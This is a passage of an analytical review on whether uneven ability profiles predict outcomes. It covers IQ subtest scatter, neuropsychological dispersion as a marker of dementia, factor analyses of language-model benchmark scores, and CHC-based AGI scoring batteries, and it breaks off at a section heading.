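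*Validity of the full-scale IQ when there is significant variability* (2007) tested whether IQ predicts achievement less well when a person's scores are uneven. In three samples of 412, 460 and 136 participants, it matched people whose broad ability scores differed significantly from one another with people whose scores did not. The matched participants had the same full-scale IQ, age, gender and ethnicity, and in the special-education sample the same type of disability. Full-scale IQ predicted reading and mathematics in all three samples. Adding variability did not significantly improve the prediction, and neither did adding its interaction with IQ, which tests whether IQ predicts less well when scores vary. Of the studies of people, this one is closest to the question about AI because it compares more and less uneven profiles with the same average.

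*Structural and Incremental Validity of the Full-Scale IQ* (Slaughter, 2023) describes opposing evidence from Catherine Fiorello, James Hale and colleagues. In 2002 they divided children into those with flat profiles and those with uneven ones. Full-scale IQ mostly reflected what the parts of the test had in common in the flat group, but what was specific to each part in the uneven group. They concluded that full-scale IQ does not represent the general ability of children with uneven scores, and in 2007 they found the same in children with disabilities. Several critics objected to the method. One problem is that the result partly follows from how the groups were formed, since scores will necessarily have less in common in a group of children selected because their scores disagree.

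Slaughter's own study used 1,211 college students referred to a university clinic for evaluation. About half of them (616) had significant variability among the four main scores of the adult Wechsler test. Even in this half, a general factor accounted for the largest share of the variation in scores, and full-scale IQ strongly predicted achievement. The four main scores together added significantly to the prediction, though each one added very little. The average therefore remains useful when a profile is uneven, but it misses some predictive information in the separate scores.

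### Strengths and weaknesses on a second test

A strength or weakness in this kind of analysis is an ipsative score, which means a score taken relative to the person's own average. Ipsative scores are less reliable than the scores they come from. If every subtest has reliability r, and any two subtests correlate at c, the reliability of one subtest's distance from the person's average is

(r − c) / (1 − c)

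With the invented but realistic values r = 0.80 and c = 0.60, the result is 0.50. The average of ten such subtests would have a reliability of about 0.97, because errors on single subtests largely cancel out. Subtracting that average from a subtest score removes what the subtests have in common but leaves most of the error. The more strongly the subtests correlate, the larger the share of error in what remains.

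If a weakness is real and lasting, it should reappear when the child retakes the test. In *Temporal Stability of WISC–III Subtest Composite* (2004), Watkins and Canivez reported on 579 students, nearly all in special education, who had taken the WISC-III twice, on average 2.8 years apart. They followed Kaufman and Lichtenberger's rules exactly to classify each student as strong, average or weak in 66 abilities. Twelve of these abilities were based on single subtests and 54 on combinations of subtests. They measured agreement between the two occasions with kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

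| Classification | Agreement between the two tests (kappa) |
|---|---|
| Strength or weakness in a combination of subtests (median of 54) | −0.01 |
| Strength or weakness in a single subtest (median of 12) | 0.02 |
| High scatter among verbal subtests | −0.01 |
| High scatter among performance subtests | 0.10 |
| Full-scale IQ below 70 | 0.52 |
| Reading score below 85 | 0.50 |
| Diagnosis of learning disability | 0.75 |

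A student with an apparent weakness on the first test was hardly more likely than anyone else to have it on the second. The amount of scatter was just as unstable. Full-scale IQ and reading agreed much better between tests, even though they also had cut-offs, which exaggerate instability because a small change in score can move a child across one. The instability could also be real, because children develop and special teaching may strengthen a weak area, but agreement was just as poor among the 66 students retested in less than two years. Whether or not the change is real, a weakness that has disappeared by the next test is a poor basis for long-term advice.

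Apparent strengths and weaknesses were also very common. Of the 145 students who took all 12 subtests both times, 68 percent had at least one significant weakness on the first test and 63 percent had at least one significant strength. The average student had six or seven strengths and weaknesses each time. A statistically significant difference can still be common, so a psychologist who searches 66 abilities will nearly always find something to interpret.

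Kaufman replied that a pattern becomes reliable once clinical observations or other information support it. This is reasonable if the other information is independent. For example, a low arithmetic score means more when a teacher has separately reported trouble with numbers. But if the subtest pattern is close to chance, the teacher's report provides most of the evidence. A psychologist with six or seven hypotheses about a child will also probably find some support for at least one. Watkins and Canivez cite research showing that psychologists are especially prone to error when they combine many pieces of information informally.

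Slaughter lists Gregg Macmann and David Barnett (1997) and Ryan McGill and colleagues (2018) among the researchers who advise psychologists to rely mainly on full-scale IQ. Surveys show that many practitioners still give more weight to scatter, and training programmes and test manuals still encourage this.

### Dispersion and later decline

Neuropsychologists call variation across one person's scores on different tests dispersion, and distinguish it from inconsistency, which is variation over repeated trials of a single task. They have good reason to expect dispersion to matter, because brain disease often harms some abilities before others. If a person has a T-score of 50 on each of seven tests and disease lowers the memory score to 30, the average falls by only 2.9 points, but the standard deviation of the seven scores rises from 0 to 7.

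In a meta-analysis of 35 studies, *Global and domain-specific cognitive intraindividual variability associations with neurodegenerative diagnoses*, Terao, Erani and colleagues (2026) found that dispersion was moderately higher in people with mild cognitive impairment or Alzheimer's disease than in healthy older people, and that it rose with severity. But this difference does not show that dispersion can warn of a disease in advance, and single studies do not always find it in people with mild impairment. In *Intraindividual Variability across Neuropsychological Tests*, Halliday, Stawski and colleagues (2018) measured an average dispersion of 16.4 points on the T-scale in 7 people with Alzheimer's disease, 7.4 in 23 people with mild impairment and 7.9 in 30 healthy people.

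Terao and colleagues tested whether dispersion predicts later cognitive impairment, using records of 20,715 Americans who were on average 71 years old and had no impairment at their first visit. After an average follow-up of 4.6 years, about 18 percent had some impairment or dementia. Each one-point rise in dispersion at the first visit was associated with 4.1 times the odds of a worse outcome (95 percent confidence interval 3.5 to 4.7).

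However, one point is a very large difference on the scale Terao and colleagues used, where the standard deviation between people was 0.29. For two people one standard deviation apart, the odds ratio is only about 1.5 (4.1 to the power 0.29). If a typical person's risk of impairment were 18 percent, someone one standard deviation more uneven would have a risk of about 25 percent. That difference matters across thousands of people, but it is little help in predicting which of them will become ill. Among participants who later died and had an autopsy, higher dispersion also went with more of the plaques and tangles of Alzheimer's disease and with several other kinds of damage. Terao and colleagues call dispersion a sensitive but non-specific marker.

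Researchers have also studied dispersion in people with HIV, who have a higher risk of cognitive impairment. *Exploring the potential of cognitive intra-individual variability in HIV care and research* (Phaowiriya, Del Bene and colleagues, 2026) reviews 22 articles. One study followed 708 people for 14 years. Those with high dispersion at one visit, or a large increase between visits, had more severe cognitive impairment at later visits. People with high dispersion were also more likely to die before the next visit. Other studies in the review link high dispersion to missed medication and difficulty managing daily life.

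These associations do not show that uneven abilities cause the harm. In people with HIV, high dispersion is associated with structural changes in the brain, a weakened immune system and missed medication, any of which could contribute to an early death. Missed medication could be both a cause and an effect of high dispersion, since untreated infection can damage cognition and people with damaged cognition forget their pills. One study of 131 people in the American South also found higher dispersion among those with less education or an income below the poverty line. Fatigue, mood and poor sleep on the day of the test may also increase dispersion. Clinics could not yet use dispersion to decide who needs treatment, because there are no agreed cut-offs for what is abnormal.

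The most striking figure comes from *Intraindividual cognitive variability predicts amyloid beta, tau PET, and dementia conversion* (Fonseca, Lila and colleagues, 2026), a study of adults with Down syndrome. Nearly all of them develop the brain changes of Alzheimer's disease, but not all develop dementia. The prediction analysis covered 194 people who had no impairment at the start. Over roughly three years, 16 developed mild cognitive impairment and 6 developed dementia. The odds ratio for dispersion across tests of memory and executive function (control over one's own attention and responses) was 25.2, with a confidence interval from 4.06 to 156.37.

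The interval is so wide because 22 cases are very few for a model that also included age, sex, level of intellectual disability, a genetic risk factor, study site and the time between visits. That is about three cases per predictor, while a common rule of thumb is ten. The data suggest that dispersion is associated with a higher risk, but they are too limited to show whether the odds are four times as high or a hundred times. Age alone explained 38 percent of the variance in the outcome, compared with 18.7 percent for dispersion. The dispersion model classified about 89 percent of people correctly, but predicting that nobody would decline would have been right 88.7 percent of the time, because 172 of the 194 people received no new diagnosis. Dispersion did not significantly predict decline on a general cognitive test once Fonseca and colleagues had corrected for the number of comparisons.

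### Dispersion or a low average

In the seven-test example, memory loss both raised dispersion and lowered the average. Dispersion could therefore predict dementia simply because people in the early stages have lower scores. To find out whether dispersion improves the prediction, researchers have to control for the average, and they disagree about how.

Terao and colleagues measured unevenness with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the average. They argue that this helps to separate harmful unevenness from that of healthy people with a few very high scores. But a lower average raises the coefficient even when the scores are no more uneven. With a standard deviation of 8, the coefficient is 0.16 for a person whose average is 50 and 0.20 for a person whose average is 40. Terao and colleagues did not adjust for the average separately, so their odds ratio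 may partly reflect low scores. Their typical coefficient of 0.89 is also several times what T-scores would normally give, which makes the result hard to compare with those of other studies.

The standard deviation also has a weakness. *Intra-Individual Variability Across Fluid Cognition Can Reveal Qualitatively Different Cognitive Styles* points out that groups with higher averages tend to have larger variances, so a difference in spread between two groups may reflect a difference in level. The best solution seems to be to include the average, the standard deviation and their interaction as predictors in the model. Nguyen and Chang's comparison of older people with and without mild impairment supports this approach. It also found that among people with low averages, the entorhinal cortex, which Alzheimer's disease damages early, tended to be thicker in those with even scores than in those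 with uneven ones. One possible reason is that people with low scores on everything may always have had them, while a low average with a wide spread may mean that the person has lost particular abilities.

Fonseca and colleagues did add the average to their model. The odds ratio for dispersion across memory and executive tests was then 5.1, with an interval from 1.1 to 23.4, and the average itself was not a significant predictor. Some of the drop from 25.2 may come from a change of units, because this analysis used standardised values. Dispersion still appears to help with prediction, but the lower end of the interval is close to 1, the value that would mean no effect. In one analysis of early brain changes, adding the average reversed the association, so that higher dispersion went with a lower risk. Such results are common when two predictors are strongly correlated and the sample is small.

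Other evidence that dispersion has predictive value of its own is stronger. Terao and colleagues cite their group's earlier review of 44 articles, which found strong evidence that dispersion is associated with dementia and related outcomes even after adjustment for the average score. Halliday and colleagues describe a long-term study of older people from the general population in which dispersion predicted dementia independently of performance on each individual test. A larger study of older women found the same, although the effect was weaker in those with good verbal memory. The comparison with individual tests is important because a doctor who already knows that a patient's memory score is very low may learn little from knowing that the scores are uneven.

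Even so, dispersion is a noisy measure. Kiselica, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *Developing and validating normed scores for cognitive dispersion among older adults*, retested 2,224 older people without cognitive impairment. The group's average dispersion hardly changed, but people's first and second values correlated at only 0.35 to 0.51. If the changes were mostly error, that error would shrink any correlation between dispersion and a later outcome to about 60 to 70 percent of its true size. In a separate sample of 982 people, dispersion rose with biological signs of Alzheimer's disease among those who already had cognitive impairment, but not among those without it.

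### Why the two fields differ

Scatter among IQ subtest scores adds little to predictions of reading or mathematics scores, because those tests resemble the subtests and the subtest average already predicts them well. Scatter may be more useful for detecting dementia, which is a decline from an earlier level. Doctors often have no earlier scores for comparison, so an unusually low score among otherwise good ones may be the only sign in a single session that something has changed.

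The populations also differ. In schools, uneven scores are normal, and much of the unevenness does not last. In a group of older people, some have a disease that is beginning to damage particular abilities, so at least one important cause of unevenness in the group also causes the outcome. Kiselica and colleagues found that dispersion is associated with biological signs only in impaired people, which supports this explanation, although the results of Terao and colleagues suggest that a weaker association exists earlier.

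Dispersion is not very reliable in older adults either, so better tests are probably not the reason. A weak association can show up in a large sample despite a lot of error, so a measure can predict outcomes across 20,715 people and still be of little use for one patient.

Researchers in the two fields also judge effect sizes differently. By a standard approximation, an odds ratio of 1.5 per standard deviation corresponds to about 5 percent of the variation in underlying risk. Shape added roughly as much in the school study, and Watkins and Glutting dismissed it. A small improvement may be useful when the outcome is dementia and the extra calculation takes no effort, but it would not justify a teaching plan for a particular child. The school researchers also tested scatter more strictly, because they always controlled for full-scale IQ first. Some neuropsychologists control for the average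 in the same way, but others rely on the coefficient of variation.

### What a test on AI systems would need

A study of whether uneven AI systems fail more often would first have to show that their profiles are repeatable, which researchers could do by giving each system two separate sets of questions on the same abilities. An AI system is easier to retest than a child because it does not tire or mature between sessions, provided its developer leaves it unchanged. But its ipsative scores, which measure each ability against the system's own average, can still be unreliable, as they can in people. If scores on different abilities correlated at 0.90 across systems, and each had a reliability of 0.95, the ipsative scores would have a reliability of only 0.50.

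They would also need to know how much unevenness is ordinary. Someone who compares a system's results on 60 benchmarks with its own average, at the usual 5 percent significance level, should expect about three false positives even if its abilities are all equal. If its abilities do differ, many more results will be significant, as they were for the students, and most of these may have no practical importance.

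A study of whether uneven scores predict AI failures should measure failures in actual use, or in a close imitation of it, rather than scores on another benchmark. The average would probably predict benchmark scores better than the spread would, as it did for reading and mathematics tests in schools. Researchers would then compare systems with the same average, or enter the average, the spread and their interaction as separate terms in a statistical model. They should also include the lowest score, because otherwise an apparent effect of unevenness may only reflect one severe weakness.

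Sample size would be a serious obstacle. A study needs roughly 190 independent cases to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2, about the strength implied by the results of Terao and colleagues. Few studies of AI include that many systems, and versions of the same model are far from independent. If the failures of interest are rare, the number of failures matters even more, as it did in the Down syndrome study, with its 22 cases.

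The medical explanation for dispersion does not transfer easily to AI. An uneven profile can predict dementia because a disease is already present and will get worse, but an AI system that nobody modifies has no comparable disease. Its unevenness could predict failure only if people gave it tasks that depend on weaknesses it already has. That is closer to what happens in schools, where shape improved the prediction a little and scatter did not.

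## Factor analyses of AI benchmark scores

Full-scale IQ is a useful summary because people who do well on one subtest tend to do well on the others. Psychologists study this tendency with factor analysis, and since 2023 researchers have applied the method to language models, using benchmarks in place of subtests. Most of them find one large dimension behind the scores, called a general factor. A general factor is compatible with any amount of unevenness in the models' abilities.

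### How the method works

The analysis starts from a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) uses such a table, with 591 models and 12 tests. Three of the tests are enough to show the steps. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. In WinoGrande, it completes ambiguous sentences, and in GSM8K, it solves grade-school arithmetic word problems.

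The first step is to standardise each column by subtracting its average across models and dividing by its standard deviation. The averages were 72.2 percent on HellaSwag, 74.3 on WinoGrande and 18.1 on GSM8K, and the standard deviations were 21.0, 13.8 and 21.4. A model that scored 93, 88 and 40 percent would therefore get a standardised score of about 1.0 on all three.

The second step is to correlate every pair of columns. HellaSwag correlated at 0.95 with WinoGrande and at 0.58 with GSM8K, and WinoGrande correlated at 0.69 with GSM8K.

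The third step is to extract the dimensions. The simplest method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of standardised scores that varies most from model to model. Each standardised test has a variance of 1, so the three tests have a total variance of 3. The first component has a variance, or eigenvalue, of 2.49, which is 83 percent of the total. Each later component captures as much of the remaining variance as possible.

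The last step is to read the loadings, which are the correlations between each test and the component. Here they are 0.94 for HellaSwag, 0.97 for WinoGrande and 0.82 for GSM8K. Squaring a loading gives the share of the test's variation that the component accounts for, which is about 66 percent for GSM8K. If all the loadings are high and positive, researchers call the component a general factor.

The size of the first component depends mostly on the average correlation r̄ between the K benchmarks. Its share of the variance is at least

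[1 + (K − 1) r̄] / K

Factor analysis in the strict sense differs from component analysis in its treatment of error. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, writes the model as

x = Lf + e

where x is a model's scores, f its unobserved abilities, L the loadings and e whatever is peculiar to each benchmark, such as confusing instructions or luck. Component analysis in effect sets e to zero. Some studies therefore report shares of the total variance and others shares of the variance that the benchmarks have in common, and the two kinds of percentage are not comparable.

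Researchers must also decide how many factors to keep. Kaiser's rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1. Parallel analysis is usually stricter and keeps a component only if its eigenvalue is larger than 95 percent of the corresponding eigenvalues from random data. Most programs can also rotate the factors, describing the same solution along different axes so that each test loads mainly on one factor. Rotation makes the factors easier to name, but it also divides the variance more equally among them.

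### Early studies

The first study of this kind seemed to show several separate abilities. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models, most from the GPT-3 generation, on 27 tasks. They found three factors, which they called comprehension (33 percent of the variance), language modelling, or predicting the next word of a text (31 percent), and reasoning (17 percent). Models with extra training to follow instructions tended to score higher on reasoning and lower on language modelling, so a change that improves one ability may harm another.

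The statistical fit was poor, with a score of 0.70 on a common index that should be at least 0.90. This is unsurprising because the analysis estimated more than a hundred parameters from 29 models. A second method, better suited to small samples, grouped the tasks similarly.

These results do not rule out a general factor. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, so by the formula above, the first component must have explained at least 58 percent of the variance before rotation. The three factors also correlated with one another, at 0.22 to 0.51. Much of the apparent conflict between this study and later ones comes from the rotation.

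Ilić and Gignac expected to find four factors, based on a theory of human intelligence, but the four-factor model gave impossible results, including negative variances. Their final model has a general factor, which accounts for 65.6 percent of the variance, and a smaller factor for knowledge and reading. The correlations between tests were all positive and averaged 0.73. In people, the average is usually 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the variance.

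Part of this difference comes from the tests. The AI tests had a median of 300 questions, far more than a person could answer without tiring, so luck reduced the correlations less than it does in tests of people. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. Three sets of knowledge questions correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, which makes them almost the same test counted three times. No test covered spatial ability.

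### Studies since 2025

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks, using data from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on models from many developers. Parallel analysis kept one factor, which accounted for 75 percent of the total variance. The loadings ran from 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The factor therefore accounted for 89 percent of the variance in scores on the first and 59 percent on the second.

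Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a later snapshot of the same leaderboard, from July 2026. The main analysis covers 12 benchmarks and 96 configurations, each a model at one reasoning-effort setting. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work or multi-step tasks that use tools. The first component explained 79.4 percent of the total variance, and both Kaiser's rule and parallel analysis kept only one factor. The four work and tool-use benchmarks did not form a separate factor.

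Zhu also tested whether extra factors help predict a model's score on a work benchmark from its scores on the other eleven. Three factors predicted better than one with linear methods, but they reduced squared error by only 0.037, with scores scaled to a variance of 1. One factor predicted better with methods based on decision trees.

Kearns analysed 4,395 open models on 19 groups of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The first factor accounted for 72 percent of the shared variance and partly tracked model size. Kearns considers it largely a stand-in for size and proposes a model that includes size and puts scores on a logistic scale, which resembles log-odds. In that model, the two largest factors account for 41 and 36 percent. Without size, the logistic model gives almost the same result, 41 and 37 percent. The change of scale therefore seems to have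 split the first factor, and the adjustment for size had little effect. As with the jaggedness index, the result depends on which differences in score are treated as equal steps of ability.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collected published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. For the 19 models with scores on all five core benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90 percent of the variance.

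| Study | Models | Tests | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three rotated factors with 33, 31 and 17% of the variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor with 65.6% of the total variance |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | First factor with 72% of the shared variance, or 41% on a logistic scale |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | One factor with 75% of the total variance |
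| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | First component with 90% of the total variance |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | First component with 79.4% of the total variance |

The differences between these percentages mean less than they seem to. Ilić and Gignac's average correlation of 0.73 implies that the first component explains at least 75 percent of the variance, so their figure of 65.6 percent partly reflects their choice of statistical model. In *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models*, Holm, Hansen and Nielsen (2024) report two figures for the same eight Danish tasks. They attribute 95 percent of the variance to one factor in the abstract, but 75 percent to the first principal component in the results section.

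Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a lower figure, with the first component explaining about half the variance. One likely reason is that its benchmarks are more varied, covering video, computer use and games as well as mathematics and coding. Epoch AI also filled in many missing scores with estimates from similar models. In a separate comparison of 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between those in different categories, so even benchmarks from different categories rank models in a similar order.

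The number of factors depends just as much on the method. Zhu cites a 2026 study by Maimon and colleagues that used Kaiser's rule and a threshold for total variance, and found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks. Parallel analysis can also get the number wrong, and did so about a quarter of the time in research cited by Ilić and Gignac.

### Why a general factor is compatible with jaggedness

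The invented models below have scores on three tests, measured in human standard deviations. K, L and M form one group, and U, V and W form another.

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 2.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 | 1.63 |
| L | 2.2 | 0.2 | −1.8 | 1.63 |
| M | 2.4 | 0.4 | −1.6 | 1.63 |
| U | 0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.08 |
| V | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| W | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.08 |

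In the first group, L beats K by 0.2 on every test, and M beats L by the same amount. All the correlations are 1, so a single factor accounts for all the variance. Yet each model is far above people on the first test and far below them on the third, with a jaggedness index (J) of 1.63. In the second group, every correlation is −0.5 and there is no general factor, but each model is almost perfectly even.

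The reason lies in the first step of the method. A model's score on a test, in human standard deviations, is the sum of three parts:

z = a + bg + e

Here a is the average score of all the models on that test, g is this model's general ability relative to the other models, b is how much scores on the test rise with g, and e is the remainder. Standardising the scores subtracts a, so the factor analysis describes only how models differ from one another. J measures the spread of the whole sum, including a. For K, L and M, the values of a are 2.2, 0.2 and −1.8, and they account for all the unevenness.

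Models can differ in how uneven they are even when a general factor explains their scores. If b is 2 on one test and 0.5 on another, three models could score (0, 0), (2, 0.5) and (4, 1). The correlation between the tests is again perfect, but J rises from 0 to 0.75 to 1.5 as general ability increases.

Ilić and Gignac's data show the same effect in real models. The imaginary model with 93, 88 and 40 percent failed most of the grade-school arithmetic problems, yet its standardised profile is flat because the average model failed 82 percent of them. This weakness was widespread in 2024, but no factor analysis of the standardised scores could have revealed it. Current models have long since overcome it.

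One remedy is to include people in the table. If a person with average scores of (0, 0, 0) joins K, L and M, the correlation between the first and third tests changes from 1 to −0.95. The person is worse than the models at one of these tests and better at the other, so the tests no longer share a general factor. A researcher could also report the models' average on each benchmark, which standardising discards, next to the human average.

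A weakness can also go unnoticed because no benchmark in the table tests for it. Zhu excluded the only benchmark with images from the main analysis because too few models had scores on it, yet visual perception was the main weakness on the Google DeepMind exam. Haznitrama and colleagues found that models' scores on one image-based reasoning test were almost uncorrelated with their average scores on standard benchmarks (r = 0.09). But they tested only ten models, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

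### Are models a suitable population?

Factor analysis of human test scores usually assumes a sample of independent people, but many language models are modified copies of one another. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and removed near-duplicates by comparing their scores, names and sizes. Results were very similar in samples of 2,415, 1,599 and 591 models, so obvious duplicates did not create the general factor. But models with different names may still be derived from the same base model, and Zhu's 96 configurations include the same model at several settings. All of these studies therefore have fewer independent cases than their sample sizes suggest, which makes their results less certain.

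A more serious problem is that later models are better at nearly everything, so two benchmarks will correlate across several years of models even if they are only weakly correlated among models released in the same month. Epoch AI warns that this inflates correlations most for benchmarks with few scores spread over a long period. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half the variation in the first factor. Removing the effect of date lowered the factor's share of the shared variance from 74.5 to 59.6 percent. In Krakauer's data, the same correction lowered the first component's share of the variance from 90 to 77 percent, and all ten correlations stayed positive.

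A substantial general factor therefore remains. Zhu points out that the part related to date includes real progress, so whether to remove it depends on the question. Someone describing the history of AI should leave it in, but a hospital choosing between this year's models needs to know how strongly abilities correlate among models of the same age.

Saturation usually has the opposite effect, making the general factor look weaker than it is. Once most models score above 90 percent on a benchmark, the remaining differences are small and depend more on luck and faulty questions, so the benchmark's correlations with others tend to fall.

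The hardest objection to answer is that developers train their models to do well on benchmarks. Epoch AI distinguishes two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but developers pay for all of them because customers want them all. A company with more money and better researchers would then be ahead on every benchmark, and the scores would look much the same as in the deep world.

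In the deep world, a model that leads on known benchmarks should also lead on tasks that nobody trained it for. In the contingent world it might not, and its high general score would give users false confidence. Epoch AI suggests testing which view is right with an unusual benchmark that developers have not trained for, but outsiders who don't know a model's training data cannot easily tell what is unusual for it. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is some evidence for the contingent view, though such training may also improve performance on other tasks.

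Even if the deep view is right, an ability that improves every score can leave large gaps between the scores, as it does for K, L and M.

### Second factors

A second factor means that models of similar general ability have different strengths. Epoch AI's analysis found a second component of borderline statistical significance. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks, but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics than their general ability would suggest. The five highest-scoring models were versions of Anthropic's Claude from 2024 and 2025, and the five lowest were OpenAI models, including GPT-5. Epoch AI calls the component "Claudiness" and sees it as weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic was known to concentrate on coding.

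This information helps a buyer choose between models, but it does not show that either company's models were more uneven than the other's. A low score for vision on this component means that Claude models did worse on images than other models of the same general level. All the models could still have been worse than people at vision, or all better. U, V and W also need two factors, although they are hardly uneven.

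A single strong factor can likewise hide a model with an unusual profile. In the Danish study, a small model specialised in Danish produced text well but failed tests of knowledge and understanding. Its users would certainly notice this unevenness, but one such model hardly changes the correlations across dozens of others.

Krakauer also argues that progress in one ability now involves a trade-off with another. After Krakauer removed the first component from the five core benchmarks, 7 of the 10 correlations between the remainders were negative, with an average of −0.24. But the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. The five benchmarks had almost equal weights in the first component, so each model's remainders must add up to roughly zero, and a positive remainder on one benchmark requires a negative one elsewhere. With five benchmarks of equal remaining variance, the average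 correlation would be −0.25 even if there were no trade-offs. Which benchmarks were positively correlated may still be meaningful. Competition mathematics was positively correlated with graduate science, for example, and school arithmetic with coding.

### A shrinking first factor

Krakauer's title refers to a fall in the first component over time, which appears when the models are split by release date and each group is analysed separately on four benchmarks.

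| Period | Models | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer attributes this to companies at first all following the same recipe of larger models and more data, and later specialising, for example in long chains of reasoning. This is plausible, but the last figure is almost worthless as evidence. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of the seven models from mid-2024, so that any correlation was due to chance, the first component still reached 64 percent or more in one run out of twenty. With only four models, chance would produce a share that high more often. Krakauer acknowledges that parallel analysis cannot be applied to four models and calls the apparent second factor in this period descriptive.

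The earlier fall is based on slightly better data. On five benchmarks, with seven models in each period, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92 to 77 percent, which corresponds to a drop in the average correlation from about 0.89 to 0.72. For a single pair of benchmarks, chance alone could easily produce a drop of this size between two groups of seven models. When Krakauer analysed all periods together on the four benchmarks, the first component's share stayed above 90 percent throughout.

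Even a well-established fall in the first component's share of the variance would not show that models had become more uneven. Suppose that each benchmark score is the sum of a model's general ability and a part specific to that benchmark, and that the specific parts are unrelated and always have a variance of 1. If general ability has a variance of 9, any two benchmarks correlate at 0.9, and the first of four components explains 92.5 percent of the variance. If the leading models then become more alike in general ability, so that its variance falls to 1, the correlation drops to 0.5 and the first component's share to 62.5 percent. This fall is about as large as the one Krakauer reports from 2023 to the last period, but the specific parts, which make each model's profile uneven, still vary as much as before.

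The first component can also shrink because scores on some benchmarks are close to the maximum, or because a new benchmark tests something different. To find out whether models are becoming more or less uneven, researchers would need to compare each model's scores with people's scores on the same tests at several dates, but none of these factor analyses included human scores.

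## AI systems tested on batteries modelled on human abilities

A set of popular benchmarks may not test hearing or long-term memory. Several groups have therefore taken a list of abilities from psychology and tested AI systems on each one.

### Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

These batteries are usually based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which summarises about a century of factor analyses of people's test scores. The theory has three levels, with general intelligence at the top. Below it are broad abilities, such as reasoning about new problems, acquired knowledge and visual processing, and each of these contains narrow abilities, such as induction. Kevin McGrew, who combined Raymond Cattell and John Horn's theory with John Carroll's, listed 16 broad abilities, and there are more than 80 narrow ones, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026).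 Because the theory describes people, the broad abilities include smell, touch and movement.

### Ten equal scores

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song, McGrew and colleagues, 2025) uses CHC theory to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It covers ten abilities, leaving out physical ones, and gives each a maximum of 10 points, divided among narrower tasks. Many of the tasks are easy for people, such as recalling an address that the user mentioned earlier in the day, repeating a rhythm or finding a path through a maze.

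| Ability | Examples of what it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, proofreading | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, geometry, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, planning, adapting to a new rule | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing words, sounds and images in mind | 2 | 4 |
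| Long-term memory storage | Retaining what happened in earlier sessions | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly, not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting, creating and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Recognising speech, speaking naturally, rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, calculating, reacting | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

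Fourati's calculations put GPT-5's average at 58 instead of 57. GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, but none of that gain came from memory storage, memory retrieval or speed. When each ability is rescaled to 0–100, the standard deviation of the ten scores rises from 27 for GPT-4 to 31 for GPT-5, so the better model is slightly more uneven. GPT-4's spread might have been larger if four of its scores had not been at the minimum. GPT-4 scored zero for vision and hearing only because it could not take in images or sound.

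Testers mark the tasks by hand, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different people may arrive at different totals. The grading is also coarse. Both models got none of the 4 points for avoiding invented facts, even though one may have invented far fewer than the other. A total of 100 represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, so an ordinary graduate might well score less. The points have no fixed relation to human standard deviations, so they can't be used to calculate the jaggedness index (J).

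GPT-5 was released in August 2025, and several generations of models have since surpassed it. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their project's website, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November, takes its AI scores from their table. At least one of those scores, for on-the-spot reasoning, is probably far too low for current models. Hendrycks and colleagues count the ARC-AGI puzzles as tests of this ability, and AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels in the interactive third series. The same review found that nobody had directly tested Astra on some other abilities that researchers have proposed as parts of general intelligence.

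### Google DeepMind's framework

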